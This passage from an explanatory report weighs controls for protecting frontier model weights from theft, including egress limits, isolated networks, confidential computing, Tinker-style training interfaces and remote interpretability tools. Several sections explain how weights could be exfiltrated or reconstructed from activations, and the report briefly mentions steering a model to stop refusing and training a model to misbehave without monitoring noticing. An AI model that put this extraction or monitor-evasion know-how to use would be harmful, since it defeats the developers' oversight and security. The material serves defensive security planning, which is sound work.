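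As for how much a limit hinders work, Nevo's argument about reading speed is persuasive when a person reads the results, but it doesn't apply when they go to another program. A team that uses one model's output to train another may move far more data than anyone could read, and an engineer who copies a checkpoint to a new data centre does too. Such transfers need their own approved route, or the programs at both ends have to run inside the protected area. The burden on a team therefore depends on what share of its output goes to people rather than programs.

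In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had put in place "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold its weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* gives the same reason as RAND: the weights are so large that, over a slow connection, security systems can block suspicious traffic before much has left. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and how, which had the unexpected benefit of making attacks easier to detect.

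These controls were not yet strict in 2025. Anthropic wrote that it expected "over time" to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed only that the controls make stealing its "multi-terabyte" weights more time-consuming and easier to detect. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, reports that Anthropic went further by setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.

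Anthropic's experience shows that a frontier developer can restrict outgoing traffic and keep working. It doesn't settle the dispute, because these documents don't include a rate to compare with RAND's or details of which traffic is exempt from the block. The February report's protection goals also exclude insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. RAND's limit is meant to stop these insiders. A limit at the edge of a company's network may do little to stop a researcher who has permission to move data across it.

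### Free work in an isolated network

Some work may require reading large parts of the weights without restrictions. Nevo mentions certain kinds of interpretability research, though experts disagree about whether that research needs such access. For these cases RAND proposes the isolated network, where engineers in a guarded room can run any code and produce unlimited output but can't take the data with them.

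To make this work, the company has to disable USB, Bluetooth and every other external connection, and guards have to keep storage devices from entering or leaving. At SL4, technicians also remove parts such as cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi modules, and may fill USB ports with epoxy. The protection depends on people being unable to carry much information in their heads or on paper. RAND expects it may become harder to make sure nobody is carrying a digital device.

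The room gives researchers the most freedom to work with the weights, but it is the least convenient option in other ways. They can't work from home, download a software package when they need it or use an AI assistant that runs outside. They need approval to take any file out. The network also needs enough computing power of its own to run a frontier model, and a company with offices in several cities may need several rooms. RAND considers this option promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but more expensive and harder to scale than the others.

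At SL5, RAND expects training to move to such a network and also limits what may leave with permission. Several people must approve each transfer, and transfers should be rare. Each storage device used may hold at most a hundredth of the weights, or 10 GB for a 1 TB model. The total may not exceed 50 GB a month, or 600 GB a year, the same as 50 researchers with 1 GB a month each. The cap alone would let out 100 GB in two months, so most of the protection must come from the people who inspect the transfers.

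In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to confine weights to isolated networks, and that output limits were a step towards this. In May 2026 its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* said that initial discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

Anthropic went ahead with a trial anyway. By October 2026 it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and was running real workloads in them to measure how much productivity fell. It had not focused on the physical security that such a network would need. It planned to soon run some inference systems, which serve a finished model, in isolated environments. The update doesn't say how much productivity fell, which is what other developers would most like to know. Serving a finished model is also easier to isolate than research,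 because the software changes less often than a researcher's code.

### Confidential computing

Companies routinely encrypt data while storing or sending it, but a processor normally has to decrypt model weights before using them. Even if no employee is allowed to read the weights, an administrator who controls the server may then be able to copy them from its memory. Confidential computing protects the weights during use by keeping them in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read.

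In the process Nevo describes, the weights arrive encrypted, and the key exists only inside the protected environment. The hardware there runs only code that the company has approved and cryptographically signed, so it will not run an unapproved program that would output the decrypted weights. The approved code decrypts the weights, calculates the model's answer and sends out only the answer.

RAND sets three conditions for relying on this method. The hardware must withstand physical attacks. It must generate the encryption key itself and never release it. The approved code must be unable to output the weights, the key or anything else except the model's answers. Even with the right chips, a company gains little if its engineers can load their own programs onto them.

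A more ambitious method, homomorphic encryption, would do the calculations on encrypted weights without decrypting them. According to Nevo, it is far too slow and doesn't yet work for large networks.

### What it changes on the access list

Confidential computing is most useful against people who can get at the weights without permission. The hypothetical developer from the first section had 25 system administrators who could grant themselves access. If the company ran all its copies on confidential hardware, these administrators could still start, stop and repair the servers, but would see only encrypted weights. The same applies to a cloud provider's staff who control the machines through software, and there could be many of them. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them.

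Protecting the copies that serve customers doesn't affect the 40 researchers who open checkpoints, because they use other copies. If the company moves the research copies to confidential hardware too, the researchers can run only approved code, which has the same drawbacks as reviewed functions.

Nevo points out that the hardware can't protect a company from the people who set up the system and sign its code. Anyone who can approve a program that outputs the weights effectively has access to them, even without having opened the file. A developer that uses this hardware should therefore count the people who can sign code as having access to the weights, and require at least two signers for each approval.

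The hardware also doesn't stop people from misusing the model through its normal interface or trying to imitate it by collecting its answers, and it doesn't help if someone tampered with the chip before delivery. *Security Model*, which describes a confidential service from the Canadian developer Cohere, lists two remaining risks to the secrets themselves: leaks through side effects such as timing, and attacks by people with deep physical access to the machine. The hardware therefore greatly reduces the risk from data centre technicians but doesn't eliminate it.

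### Confidential hardware in 2025 and 2026

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important, though they argued a lot about output limits. But in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for everyday use on GPUs, the chips that run large models. Nvidia's H100 had only recently become the first GPU to support it, and its design didn't address physical attacks. Nevo expected the slowdown to be fairly small once the rest of the infrastructure existed.

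Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that an ordinary processor starts the H100 GPU's calculations and handles the weights and users' text in readable form. That processor and its connection to the GPU therefore need protection too. In practice, this means nesting one protected environment inside another.

The technology was already fairly mature for the processor. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that early versions had little memory and needed purpose-built software. Newer versions protect an entire virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs ordinary programs. Cloud providers including Google and Microsoft offer these newer versions.

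The AI developer Cohere already sells a service that combines the two, though its models are not among the most capable. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the service, Model Vault Encrypted, runs models inside a protected virtual machine whose memory the cloud operator can't read. The primer says the GPU also needs protection, because weights and activations pass through its memory. An outside service from Intel checks that the environment is genuine.

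NVIDIA has published a design for a harder case, in which a company runs someone else's model on its own premises. The model's developer keeps exclusive control of the weights, while the customer controls which data goes in and where the answers go. If the design works as intended, a developer could place copies of its model on hundreds of customers' premises without letting the customers' staff read the weights.

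Anthropic has also studied the approach, and in June 2025 it published *Confidential Inference Systems*, a paper on design principles and risks, with the security company Pattern Labs. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, presents the method as a way to protect both weights and users' data. The paper doesn't show that Anthropic runs Claude this way. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027. Customers who want privacy may therefore pay for hardware that also protects the weights.

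The tamperproof devices that RAND proposes for SL5 would go further, because the hardware would prevent them from doing anything except running and fine-tuning a model. Even someone who could sign code could not get the weights out. RAND compares this to how the companies that vouch for websites' identities protect their most important keys. In 2024 it knew of no such device for AI models. Designers would have to work out how to copy weights between devices when demand rises, and how thousands of chips could exchange weights during training. RAND therefore expects that initial training may have to happen in an isolated network, with the finished model leaving only inside one of these devices.

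## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Researchers train existing models further either on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding successful attempts at a task (reinforcement learning). To do this, they usually write a Python script and run it on a machine with GPUs. The script loads the weights into the machine's memory, feeds in data, adjusts the weights and saves the result.

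This gives the researcher direct access as a side effect. Anyone who can edit the script can add a line that copies the original weights to disk. This work normally produces large files, so a thief could move the copy out in pieces without looking very unusual. The researcher can also train or query the model without the company's monitoring software recording it.

A researcher can fine-tune a model or train it with reinforcement learning without seeing any of its weights, although the machine doing the training has to read all of them. The researcher only has to send data, have the machine compute a loss and its gradients, update the model, sample text to see what changed, and save progress.

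### The Tinker interface

Thinking Machines, an American company founded by former OpenAI staff, built its Tinker service around those operations and launched it in October 2025. The customer writes a training script and runs it on an ordinary computer without a GPU, while Tinker's servers hold the model and do the heavy computing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, an overview of the service, lists four main functions:

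- `forward_backward` runs the customer's data through the model, computes the loss and adds up the gradients.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to update the model.
- `sample` generates text from the updated model.
- `save_state` stores a checkpoint on the server.

Tinker leaves the original weights alone and trains a LoRA add-on. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Leaving out a scaling constant, LoRA replaces each matrix *W* with:

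*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Only *B* and *A* change during training. If *W* has *n* rows and *n* columns, *B* has *n* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The rank, *r*, is small. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation* gives a default of 32. At that rank, if *n* = 10,000, *W* holds 100 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together hold 640,000, or 0.64% as many.

Because *W* never changes, many customers can share one copy of it, each with their own *B* and *A*. Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* describes pools of machines that work in fixed cycles and train several customers' add-ons in each cycle. This keeps the machines busy even when one customer sends little data or has a slow script. The drawback is that a small batch of data takes as long as a large one, and a script that waits for each reply before sending the next command uses three cycles per training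 step instead of one.

At a frontier developer, the same arrangement would let a hundred researchers run separate experiments on a few guarded copies of a model, instead of each loading their own.

### A supervised step

Suppose a researcher wants a model to answer questions in a fixed format, and one training example has a three-token answer.

1. On the researcher's computer, the script converts the example into token numbers. It attaches a 1 to each answer token and a 0 to each question token, so that only the answer counts towards the loss.
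2. The server runs the example through the model and finds the probability that the model gave each correct token. Say these are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss is −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.1), or about 4.61.
3. The server works backwards through the model to find the gradients for *B* and *A*. It returns the loss and the logarithm of each probability, known as a log-probability.
4. The researcher calls `optim_step` with a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the numbers. The server changes *B* and *A*.

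If repeated steps raise the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss falls to about 3.32. The researcher can see the loss but never sees *W*, the activations or the new values of *B* and *A*.

The documentation is less clear about gradients. Its list of outputs for each loss function includes only log-probabilities and the loss, but Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient*, a reference page from 2026, also mentions gradients among the results of `forward_backward`. A developer that copies the design to protect secret weights should keep the gradients on the server, since the researcher doesn't need them for this step.

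### A reinforcement-learning step

Suppose the researcher wants the model to get better at mathematics. The script has the model attempt a problem four times, and one attempt is correct.

| Operation | The researcher sends | The researcher gets back | What stays on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | The problem | Four attempts, with a log-probability for each token | The weights and activations |
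| Grade, on the researcher's computer | Nothing | A score for each attempt | Nothing new |
| `forward_backward` | The attempts, their log-probabilities and an "advantage" for each token | New log-probabilities and the loss | The gradients |
| `optim_step` | A learning rate | Confirmation | The updated *B* and *A* |
| Save for sampling | A name | The address of the saved version | The saved version |

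The grading program gives the correct attempt a score of 1 and the others 0, for an average of 0.25. An attempt's advantage is its score minus this average, so it is 0.75 for the correct attempt and −0.25 for each of the others.

For each token, the server multiplies the advantage by *p*/*q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave the token when it generated the attempt and *p* is the probability the version in training gives it now. The ratio corrects for small differences between the two versions. If *q* is 0.20 and *p* is 0.22, a token in the correct attempt contributes 1.1 × 0.75, or 0.825. The server adds up these contributions and changes *B* and *A* to increase the total, which makes the correct attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

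The researcher has chosen the problem, the grading and how to turn scores into advantages, all without reading any weights. Researchers can also use the same operations to implement preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and distillation, in which one model learns from another.

### Other interfaces for the same work

Older fine-tuning services, including OpenAI's, take a customer's examples and train the model with an algorithm the provider has already written. This suits a company that wants a better customer-service bot, but it is of little use to a researcher trying to improve the algorithm.

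RAND's forward and backward functions let the researcher choose the loss, but in the earlier example they sent out 50 GB for 2.5 million tokens. Tinker needs to return only one log-probability per token, so at four bytes each, 50 GB would cover 12.5 billion tokens.

Tinker also offers a way around RAND's objection to running a researcher's own loss function beside the weights. As Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* explains, the server sends the log-probabilities to the researcher's computer, which applies the custom function and calculates how the loss would change with each log-probability. The researcher's computer sends those numbers back, and the server uses them to compute the exact gradients for the model without ever receiving the custom function.

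Using a custom loss this way takes 1.5 times as much computing as a built-in loss and up to three times as long. It also works only for losses that depend on the probabilities of tokens the researcher chooses. A researcher who wants to penalise a pattern in the model's activations would need a different function. By November 2026 Tinker could also run some custom losses on the server in a single pass. This is faster, but a developer with secret weights would have to review each such loss or leave the option out.

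Tinker was not designed to keep weights secret. Anyone can download most of the models it offers, and customers can also download the versions they train. A developer that adapts it would have to remove the download function, or at least restrict it to *B* and *A*, which are of little use to a thief who lacks *W*.

### What the services had added by late 2026

Tinker started with 14 text-only models. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the service added more than 20 others over the following year, with up to a trillion weights, and that most of its models now accept images. Tinker also added role-based permissions and a log of users' actions. A developer would need both internally, to control who can train which model and to see afterwards what they did.

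Other companies have copied Tinker's interface. Baseten offers a training service with the same basic commands, and Fireworks AI has one that accepts scripts written for Tinker. TuFT is open-source software for running a shared fine-tuning service through the same interface. A developer could start with existing software, though its security team would have to review the code that handles the weights.

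Frontier developers may have something like this already. In its anniversary post, Thinking Machines Lab describes Tinker as "the same post-training API frontier labs use internally". The company is advertising a product and doesn't name any lab, but its founders have worked at one. Even if the statement is true, researchers at those labs may still have direct access to the weights by logging in to the machines behind the API.

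### Shlegeris's estimates

The week after Tinker's launch, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, made an "informed guess" that about 90% of the researchers at frontier developers whose work involves fine-tuning do it with scripts on machines that have access to the weights.

Shlegeris works outside these companies and cites no survey. Redwood also had early access to Tinker, in return for reporting bugs and letting the company mention Redwood at the launch. The guess is credible because scripts are the standard way to do this work, but it is not a measurement. It covers only researchers who fine-tune models, and it may be out of date because at least Anthropic has since cut back standing access.

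Shlegeris also thought it plausible that a majority of machine-learning research and engineering inside AI companies, "perhaps the vast majority", could be done without access to dangerous weights, meaning the weights of models more capable than any available at the time. Researchers could therefore keep full access to small or old models, which makes the claim much easier to believe. Shlegeris named research on model internals as the main exception.

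One precedent supports this view. According to Shlegeris, researchers were thrilled to stop running models themselves and sample from a central server instead. Shlegeris doubted that fine-tuning could be centralized in the same way, because earlier training services seemed too rigid, until Tinker came along and seemed flexible enough for researchers to choose it even if they had the weights.

Shlegeris added that the change would be a big win even if 10% of researchers still needed direct access. The 10% figure is hypothetical, so a developer shouldn't use it to plan its access list.

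Shlegeris warns that even through an interface, a researcher could train a model to behave badly in a way that monitoring doesn't notice, and that it is unclear whether companies can prevent or detect this.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Tinker trains only LoRA add-ons, so its value to a frontier developer depends partly on whether they work as well as full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as it was applied to all the model's layers and had enough capacity. The company trained Llama and Qwen models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for each.

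LoRA fell behind on large datasets. The documentation suggests, as a very rough rule, that *B* and *A* should together hold at least as many numbers as there are tokens to learn from. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model at rank 32, the limit is about 90 million tokens. With billions of tokens, Thinking Machines expects LoRA to do significantly worse.

The company has an interest in the answer, and so does Baseten, whose staff ran a larger comparison. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on nine models of up to 32 billion weights, using 5,000 training examples from each of four business tasks. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The gap was also small in a check on a model with 235 billion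 weights.

Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. It attributes this to how little a model learns from each attempt. An attempt graded only as right or wrong provides about one bit of information. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which provided about 320,000 bits in total. The rank-1 LoRA had about 3 million parameters in which to store them.

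Later results are mixed. *SRPO* (2026) reports that LoRA at rank 128 reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap between LoRA and full training on small reasoning models. Full training raised the average score on mathematics tests from 40.5 to 44.9, while LoRA reached 42.5 and rank-1 add-ons did badly. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, beat full training with a score of 46.6. However, the main comparison used the same learning rate for every method, and Thinking Machines finds that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full training does.

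The strongest evidence against LoRA comes from tasks with many steps. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to follow procedures such as handling an insurance claim, where the right next step depends on what the customer has said. On a scale from 1 to 5, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 for handling claims correctly, and LoRA at rank 128 scored 2.10. The scores were much closer for technical support, at 4.50 and 4.14. *TimeWarp* (2026) also found LoRA significantly worse for training agents that use websites, partly because agents trained with LoRA tended to stop early with a wrong result.

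Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best LoRA rate was about 33 times the full fine-tuning rate, so a higher rate might have helped, but undertraining is unlikely to fully explain LoRA's weaker results. On travel booking, LoRA reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning on held-out conversations (0.81 against 0.89) but followed the procedure far less well. This gap between loss and performance also weakens the reassuring results on supervised training, because both Thinking Machines and Baseten's staff relied mainly on loss to compare the two methods.

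Two models with the same score may also differ internally. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. In the reinforcement-learning runs described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about one-seventh as much as full training did and left the model's first and last layers unchanged. A safety researcher studying how full training changes the company's real model therefore can't assume that a LoRA version will show the same changes.

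LoRA is therefore good enough for many experiments, but a developer shouldn't require all its fine-tuning staff to use it, especially not those who train agents.

### Work that doesn't fit Tinker

Full fine-tuning can use the same kind of interface. The commands "compute the gradients" and "update the model" work whether the server changes 1% of the weights or all of them, and Fireworks AI already sells full-weight training on machines reserved for one customer. However, experiments can no longer share one copy of the model, and the server has to store gradients and other training state for every weight. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as sampling from the same model. Each saved version is also a complete set of weights that the developer has to keep on guarded servers.

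New optimisers are harder to develop without direct access to the weights. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Tinker lets customers choose between two, but inventing a third requires running new code on every gradient and weight. The same is true of inventing a new architecture, or model design. But researchers can do much of this work on small models that aren't worth stealing, and a new architecture often needs fresh training anyway because the old weights may not fit it.

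The difficulty comes when a researcher has an idea that works on a small model and needs to test it on a large one. The researcher can submit the finished code for review or test it on a server with an output limit. Each test may need a few days of special arrangements, but the researcher doesn't need permanent access to the frontier weights.

Very large training runs are the least certain case. Tinker can now send updated weights to servers that are still generating answers, which reduces the computing that a large reinforcement-learning run wastes when some machines wait for others. But Thinking Machines found that large batches of data, which large runs often use, sometimes hurt LoRA's performance more than they hurt full training. A developer's main run probably changes all the weights and uses code that engineers adjust during the run. None of the commercial services shows that such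 a run would work through a restricted interface at the scale of a frontier developer.

### The cost in computing

LoRA itself saves computing. For one token and an *n* × *n* matrix *W*, full fine-tuning takes about 3*n*² multiplications: *n*² to run the model forwards, *n*² to pass the gradients back, and *n*² to work out the changes to *W*. LoRA replaces the last *n*² with about 6*nr*. For *n* = 10,000 and *r* = 32, this cuts the total from 300 million to about 202 million, roughly two thirds of the original. Sharing machines between researchers saves more, because fewer machines sit idle.

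The interface adds overhead of its own. Commands and results have to cross a network, scripts may miss a cycle, and custom loss functions take an extra pass. Shlegeris didn't know whether the interface would be more or less efficient overall. Shlegeris also expected companies to put more effort into efficiency as AI takes over more of the research, which would make them less willing to accept an interface that wastes computing.

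A company could measure the slowdown by running the same jobs with and without direct access to the weights. Whether removing access is worthwhile will probably depend on the size of the job. A 10% slowdown adds $50 to a $500 experiment, a small price for keeping the weights away from another script. It adds $10 million to a $100 million run, where the company might do better to give a small team closer access under heavy supervision. It makes sense to remove direct access from small experiments first, since this costs little and probably covers most of the researchers.

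## Interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at its output. They may want to know, for example, whether a model that makes a false statement has internally marked it as false. Many of their methods use only activations, and few require a person to read the weights, although people usually list interpretability first among the kinds of research that need raw weights.

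A model's weights are the same for every input, but its activations depend on the input. For each token, a language model passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer reads the list, uses its own weights to compute a result, and adds it to the list. A researcher who records the list after layer 40 can see what the model has computed by that point, but not the weights that layer 40 used.

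### Methods that use activations

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one piece of information in the activations. To build one that detects false statements, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand statements labelled true or false and records the activations *h* at one layer. Standard statistical software then finds the coefficients *w* and the constant *b* that make this formula fit the labels best:

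*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the statement is false. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes of this kind on Llama 3.3 70B. In their tests, the probes caught 95 to 99% of the model's deceptive answers when set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chats.

Steering changes the activations instead of just reading them. To get a steering vector *v* for a trait such as flattery, the researcher subtracts the average activations for answers that don't show the trait from the average for answers that do. Adding *v* to the residual stream, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, makes the model flatter more if *α* is positive and less if it is negative. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this for flattery, malice and making things up.

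Sparse autoencoders deal with the problem that a single activation usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. An autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites *h* as a much longer list *f*, in which nearly every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from *f*. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ* Σ*fᵢ*

The first term penalises differences between *h* and the rebuilt version *ĥ*, and the second penalises using many entries of *f* at once. Ideally, each entry, or feature, then represents one recognisable concept. The autoencoder has its own weights, so training it doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it does require activations from the model, commonly 500 million vectors or more.

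In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, that activation probably carries the detail.

### Methods that use gradients or weights

Activation patching tests one activation at a time, which is slow in a model with millions of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If *g* is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to an activation *h*, then replacing *h* with *h*′ should change the score by about *g*·(*h*′ − *h*). One backward pass through the model computes every *g*. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so researchers often check the most promising activations by patching them.

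Circuit tracing combines attribution with sparse features. The researcher replaces parts of the model with features like those of an autoencoder and works out how strongly each feature raises or lowers later ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were on the path to its answer, Austin. Calculating how features affect one another takes a backward pass through the model's own attention layers. Some simpler techniques also use one of the model's matrices. For example, researchers can multiply a middle layer's activations by the model's final matrix to see which word the model would choose if it stopped at that layer.

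Other methods start from the weights. One is to subtract one checkpoint's weights from another's and examine where the differences are and what structure they have. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in this way. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) mentions another study that tracked the weights during training to find out which examples had shaped the model's behaviour. Researchers can often compare two models without reading their weights by running both on the same text and comparing the activations, but this shows only differences that the chosen text brings out.

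Weight decomposition tries to split all of a model's weights into parts that each do one job. The parts must add up to the original weights, and only a few parts should matter for any input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced one version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and demonstrated it on toy models. This method uses every weight, and its output is also a set of weights.

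The table sorts the methods by what the software uses. The sizes assume activation vectors of 10,000 numbers at two bytes each.

| Method | What the software uses | What the researcher needs to take away |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations at one or more layers | One coefficient per activation, about 20 KB |
| Steering | Activations, which it also changes | The model's replies, and perhaps one 20 KB vector |
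| Sparse autoencoder | Hundreds of millions of activation vectors | A description of each feature |
| Activation patching | Activations, which it also changes | One score per change |
| Attribution | Activations and gradients | One score per activation |
| Circuit tracing | Activations, gradients and some weight matrices | A graph of features and links |
| Checkpoint comparison | Two sets of weights, or both models' activations | A few numbers per matrix |
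| Weight decomposition | All the weights, plus activations and gradients | A description of each part |

Even in the last two rows, the output the researcher wants is small. Suppose a model has 100 layers with seven matrices each, and the researcher wants one number for how much each matrix changed between two checkpoints. The program has to read two complete copies of the weights, but its output is only 700 numbers, or less than 3 KB. As with fine-tuning, the researcher usually doesn't need to read the weights personally.

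### How nnsight runs an experiment remotely

Most interpretability software runs on a machine that the researcher controls and that has loaded the weights. With nnsight, a free tool from a team at Northeastern University, researchers can work on a model loaded on a machine they don't control. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open models loaded on shared servers.

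One of their examples uses Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the".

1. The researcher's computer loads an outline of the model, which has the names and shapes of its layers but no weights.
2. The researcher writes a few lines of Python that set three chosen activations in a middle layer to 10 and save the model's output. nnsight doesn't run these lines. It records them as a graph of operations, along with the points where the graph connects to the model.
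3. nnsight sends the graph to the server.
4. The server runs the model and carries out the extra operations when it reaches those points.
5. The server sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving. The three changes make the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth".

The graph can contain any of the 217 basic operations in PyTorch, the standard software for building such models. Researchers can use it to compute gradients, change weights and run training loops. Nearly every method in the table could therefore run this way.

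Researchers may even prefer remote access, because larger models take longer to load on one's own machine, while NDIF has already loaded them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on models with up to 66 billion weights. Sending the job to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, but was faster than running it locally for models with about 3 billion weights or more. Frontier models are far larger, so the time saved on loading should be even greater.

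By 2021, Anthropic had an internal system, Garçon, that let researchers inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster (Elhage et al., 2021). Garçon accepted arbitrary code, so several people could not safely share one copy of a model, and each user needed a separate one. Under RAND's rules, a tool like this would need an output limit, because a researcher's code could send back the weights.

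### The checks and what they miss

NDIF's protections mainly stop users from interfering with each other. The server applies each experiment's changes to that run only, so nobody can permanently alter the shared model. Users work with a copy of the weights, not the originals. They also need permission from the model's provider, which NDIF enforces through Hugging Face, the site that distributes the models. NDIF's technical guide to nnsight also has a section on a whitelist of Python modules for remote experiments.

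These checks suit open models, which authorised users can download anyway. For a developer with secret weights, giving users a copy protects the original from damage but does not prevent theft, because a copy is as useful to a thief as the original. The guide also has a section on remote model parameters, another name for weights. A security team would have to make sure that no experiment could save the weights.

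Even with that operation blocked, a user could work out the weights from activations. Many steps inside a layer multiply an input *x* by a matrix *W* to get *y* = *Wx*. If a user sets the first number in *x* to 1 and all the others to 0, *y* is the first column of *W*. Repeating this for every position gives the whole matrix. The example with "truth" and "lie" already writes chosen numbers into the input of such a matrix, so the user would only have to save that step's output as well.

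A ban on changing activations wouldn't prevent someone from recovering weights either. Someone who records *x* and *y* for 10,000 sufficiently different tokens can solve for a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix with school algebra. Gradients can be used in a similar way, because the backward pass multiplies by the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that such attacks can work even from outside the developer. For under $20, they recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models from the scores that the public service returned.

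There are two good defences. The first is to let researchers read and change only the residual stream between layers, not the inputs and outputs of individual matrices. A whole layer combines several matrices with steps that aren't simple multiplication, so working backwards to the weights is much harder, though it may still be possible. The second is a limit on output. A 10,000 × 10,000 matrix takes up 200 MB at two bytes per weight, so under RAND's suggested quota of 1 GB a month, a thief could get five such matrices a month, while a 1 TB model has the equivalent of 5,000.

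A reviewer would have other concerns too:

- **Bugs in the server:** The server has to unpack and run what users send it. The few simple operations that interpretability needs make an attack less likely to succeed, but accepting them still gives an attacker more to work with than Tinker's fixed commands do. A whitelist of modules is only as safe as the least safe module on it.
- **Other people's data:** A server may process several users' prompts together to save time. It has to check that an experiment touches only the activations from its own prompts.
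- **Missing safeguards:** A researcher can use steering to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. RAND recommends that sufficiently capable models have no separate interface that bypasses the usual limits and monitoring, so the developer should log and monitor steered replies like any others.

### How much data the activations take up

Activations take up a lot of space. A large probe experiment might record a million vectors, which take up 20 GB at 20 KB each. The 500 million vectors for a sparse autoencoder on one layer take up 10 TB, about twelve times the size of Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per weight. Recording 100 layers would take 1,000 TB.

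With a quota of 1 GB a month, a researcher could export about 50,000 vectors, one for each token of a very short novel. Exporting the data for the probe would take 20 months, and exporting the data for the autoencoder would take more than 800 years.

The company could raise the quota, but a higher quota would no longer protect the weights. A researcher allowed to export 20 GB a week, enough for one large probe experiment, could export just over 1 TB a year. With the same allowance, a thief could take a full 1 TB model within a year or, applying RAND's tenfold discount, the required 100 GB within five weeks. A guard could not easily catch this by looking at the files, since activations and weights are both long lists of two-byte numbers.

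The analysis therefore has to run where the activations are. This suits probes very well, because the server can process 20 GB of activations and send back only the 20 KB of coefficients. For steering, the server can calculate the averages, and the researcher doesn't need to export even the final vector.

A sparse autoencoder is more awkward because the trained autoencoder is also large. With 100,000 features, its two matrices hold 2 × 10,000 × 100,000 numbers, or 2 billion. At two bytes each, they take up 4 GB, which is four months of quota. With a million features, they would take up 40 GB. The autoencoder should therefore stay on the server too, where researchers can query it. Descriptions of 100,000 features at 200 bytes each take up only 20 MB.

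Training software can avoid storing the full 10 TB by generating activations as needed and discarding them after use. But the server then needs enough computing power to run the analysis as well as the model.

### The disagreement about what researchers need

RAND correctly notes that popular interpretability software gives its users full access to the weights, but this reflects how people built the tools. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list TransformerLens, pyvene, baukit and Penzai among those designed for experiments on the researcher's own machine. That design is the easiest for a small public model, whose weights need no protection. It is little evidence of whether a probe or an autoencoder could run through a restricted interface.

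In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo called the need for direct access to weights "contested" and said "some people" think certain kinds of interpretability research may require reading a lot of the weights freely.

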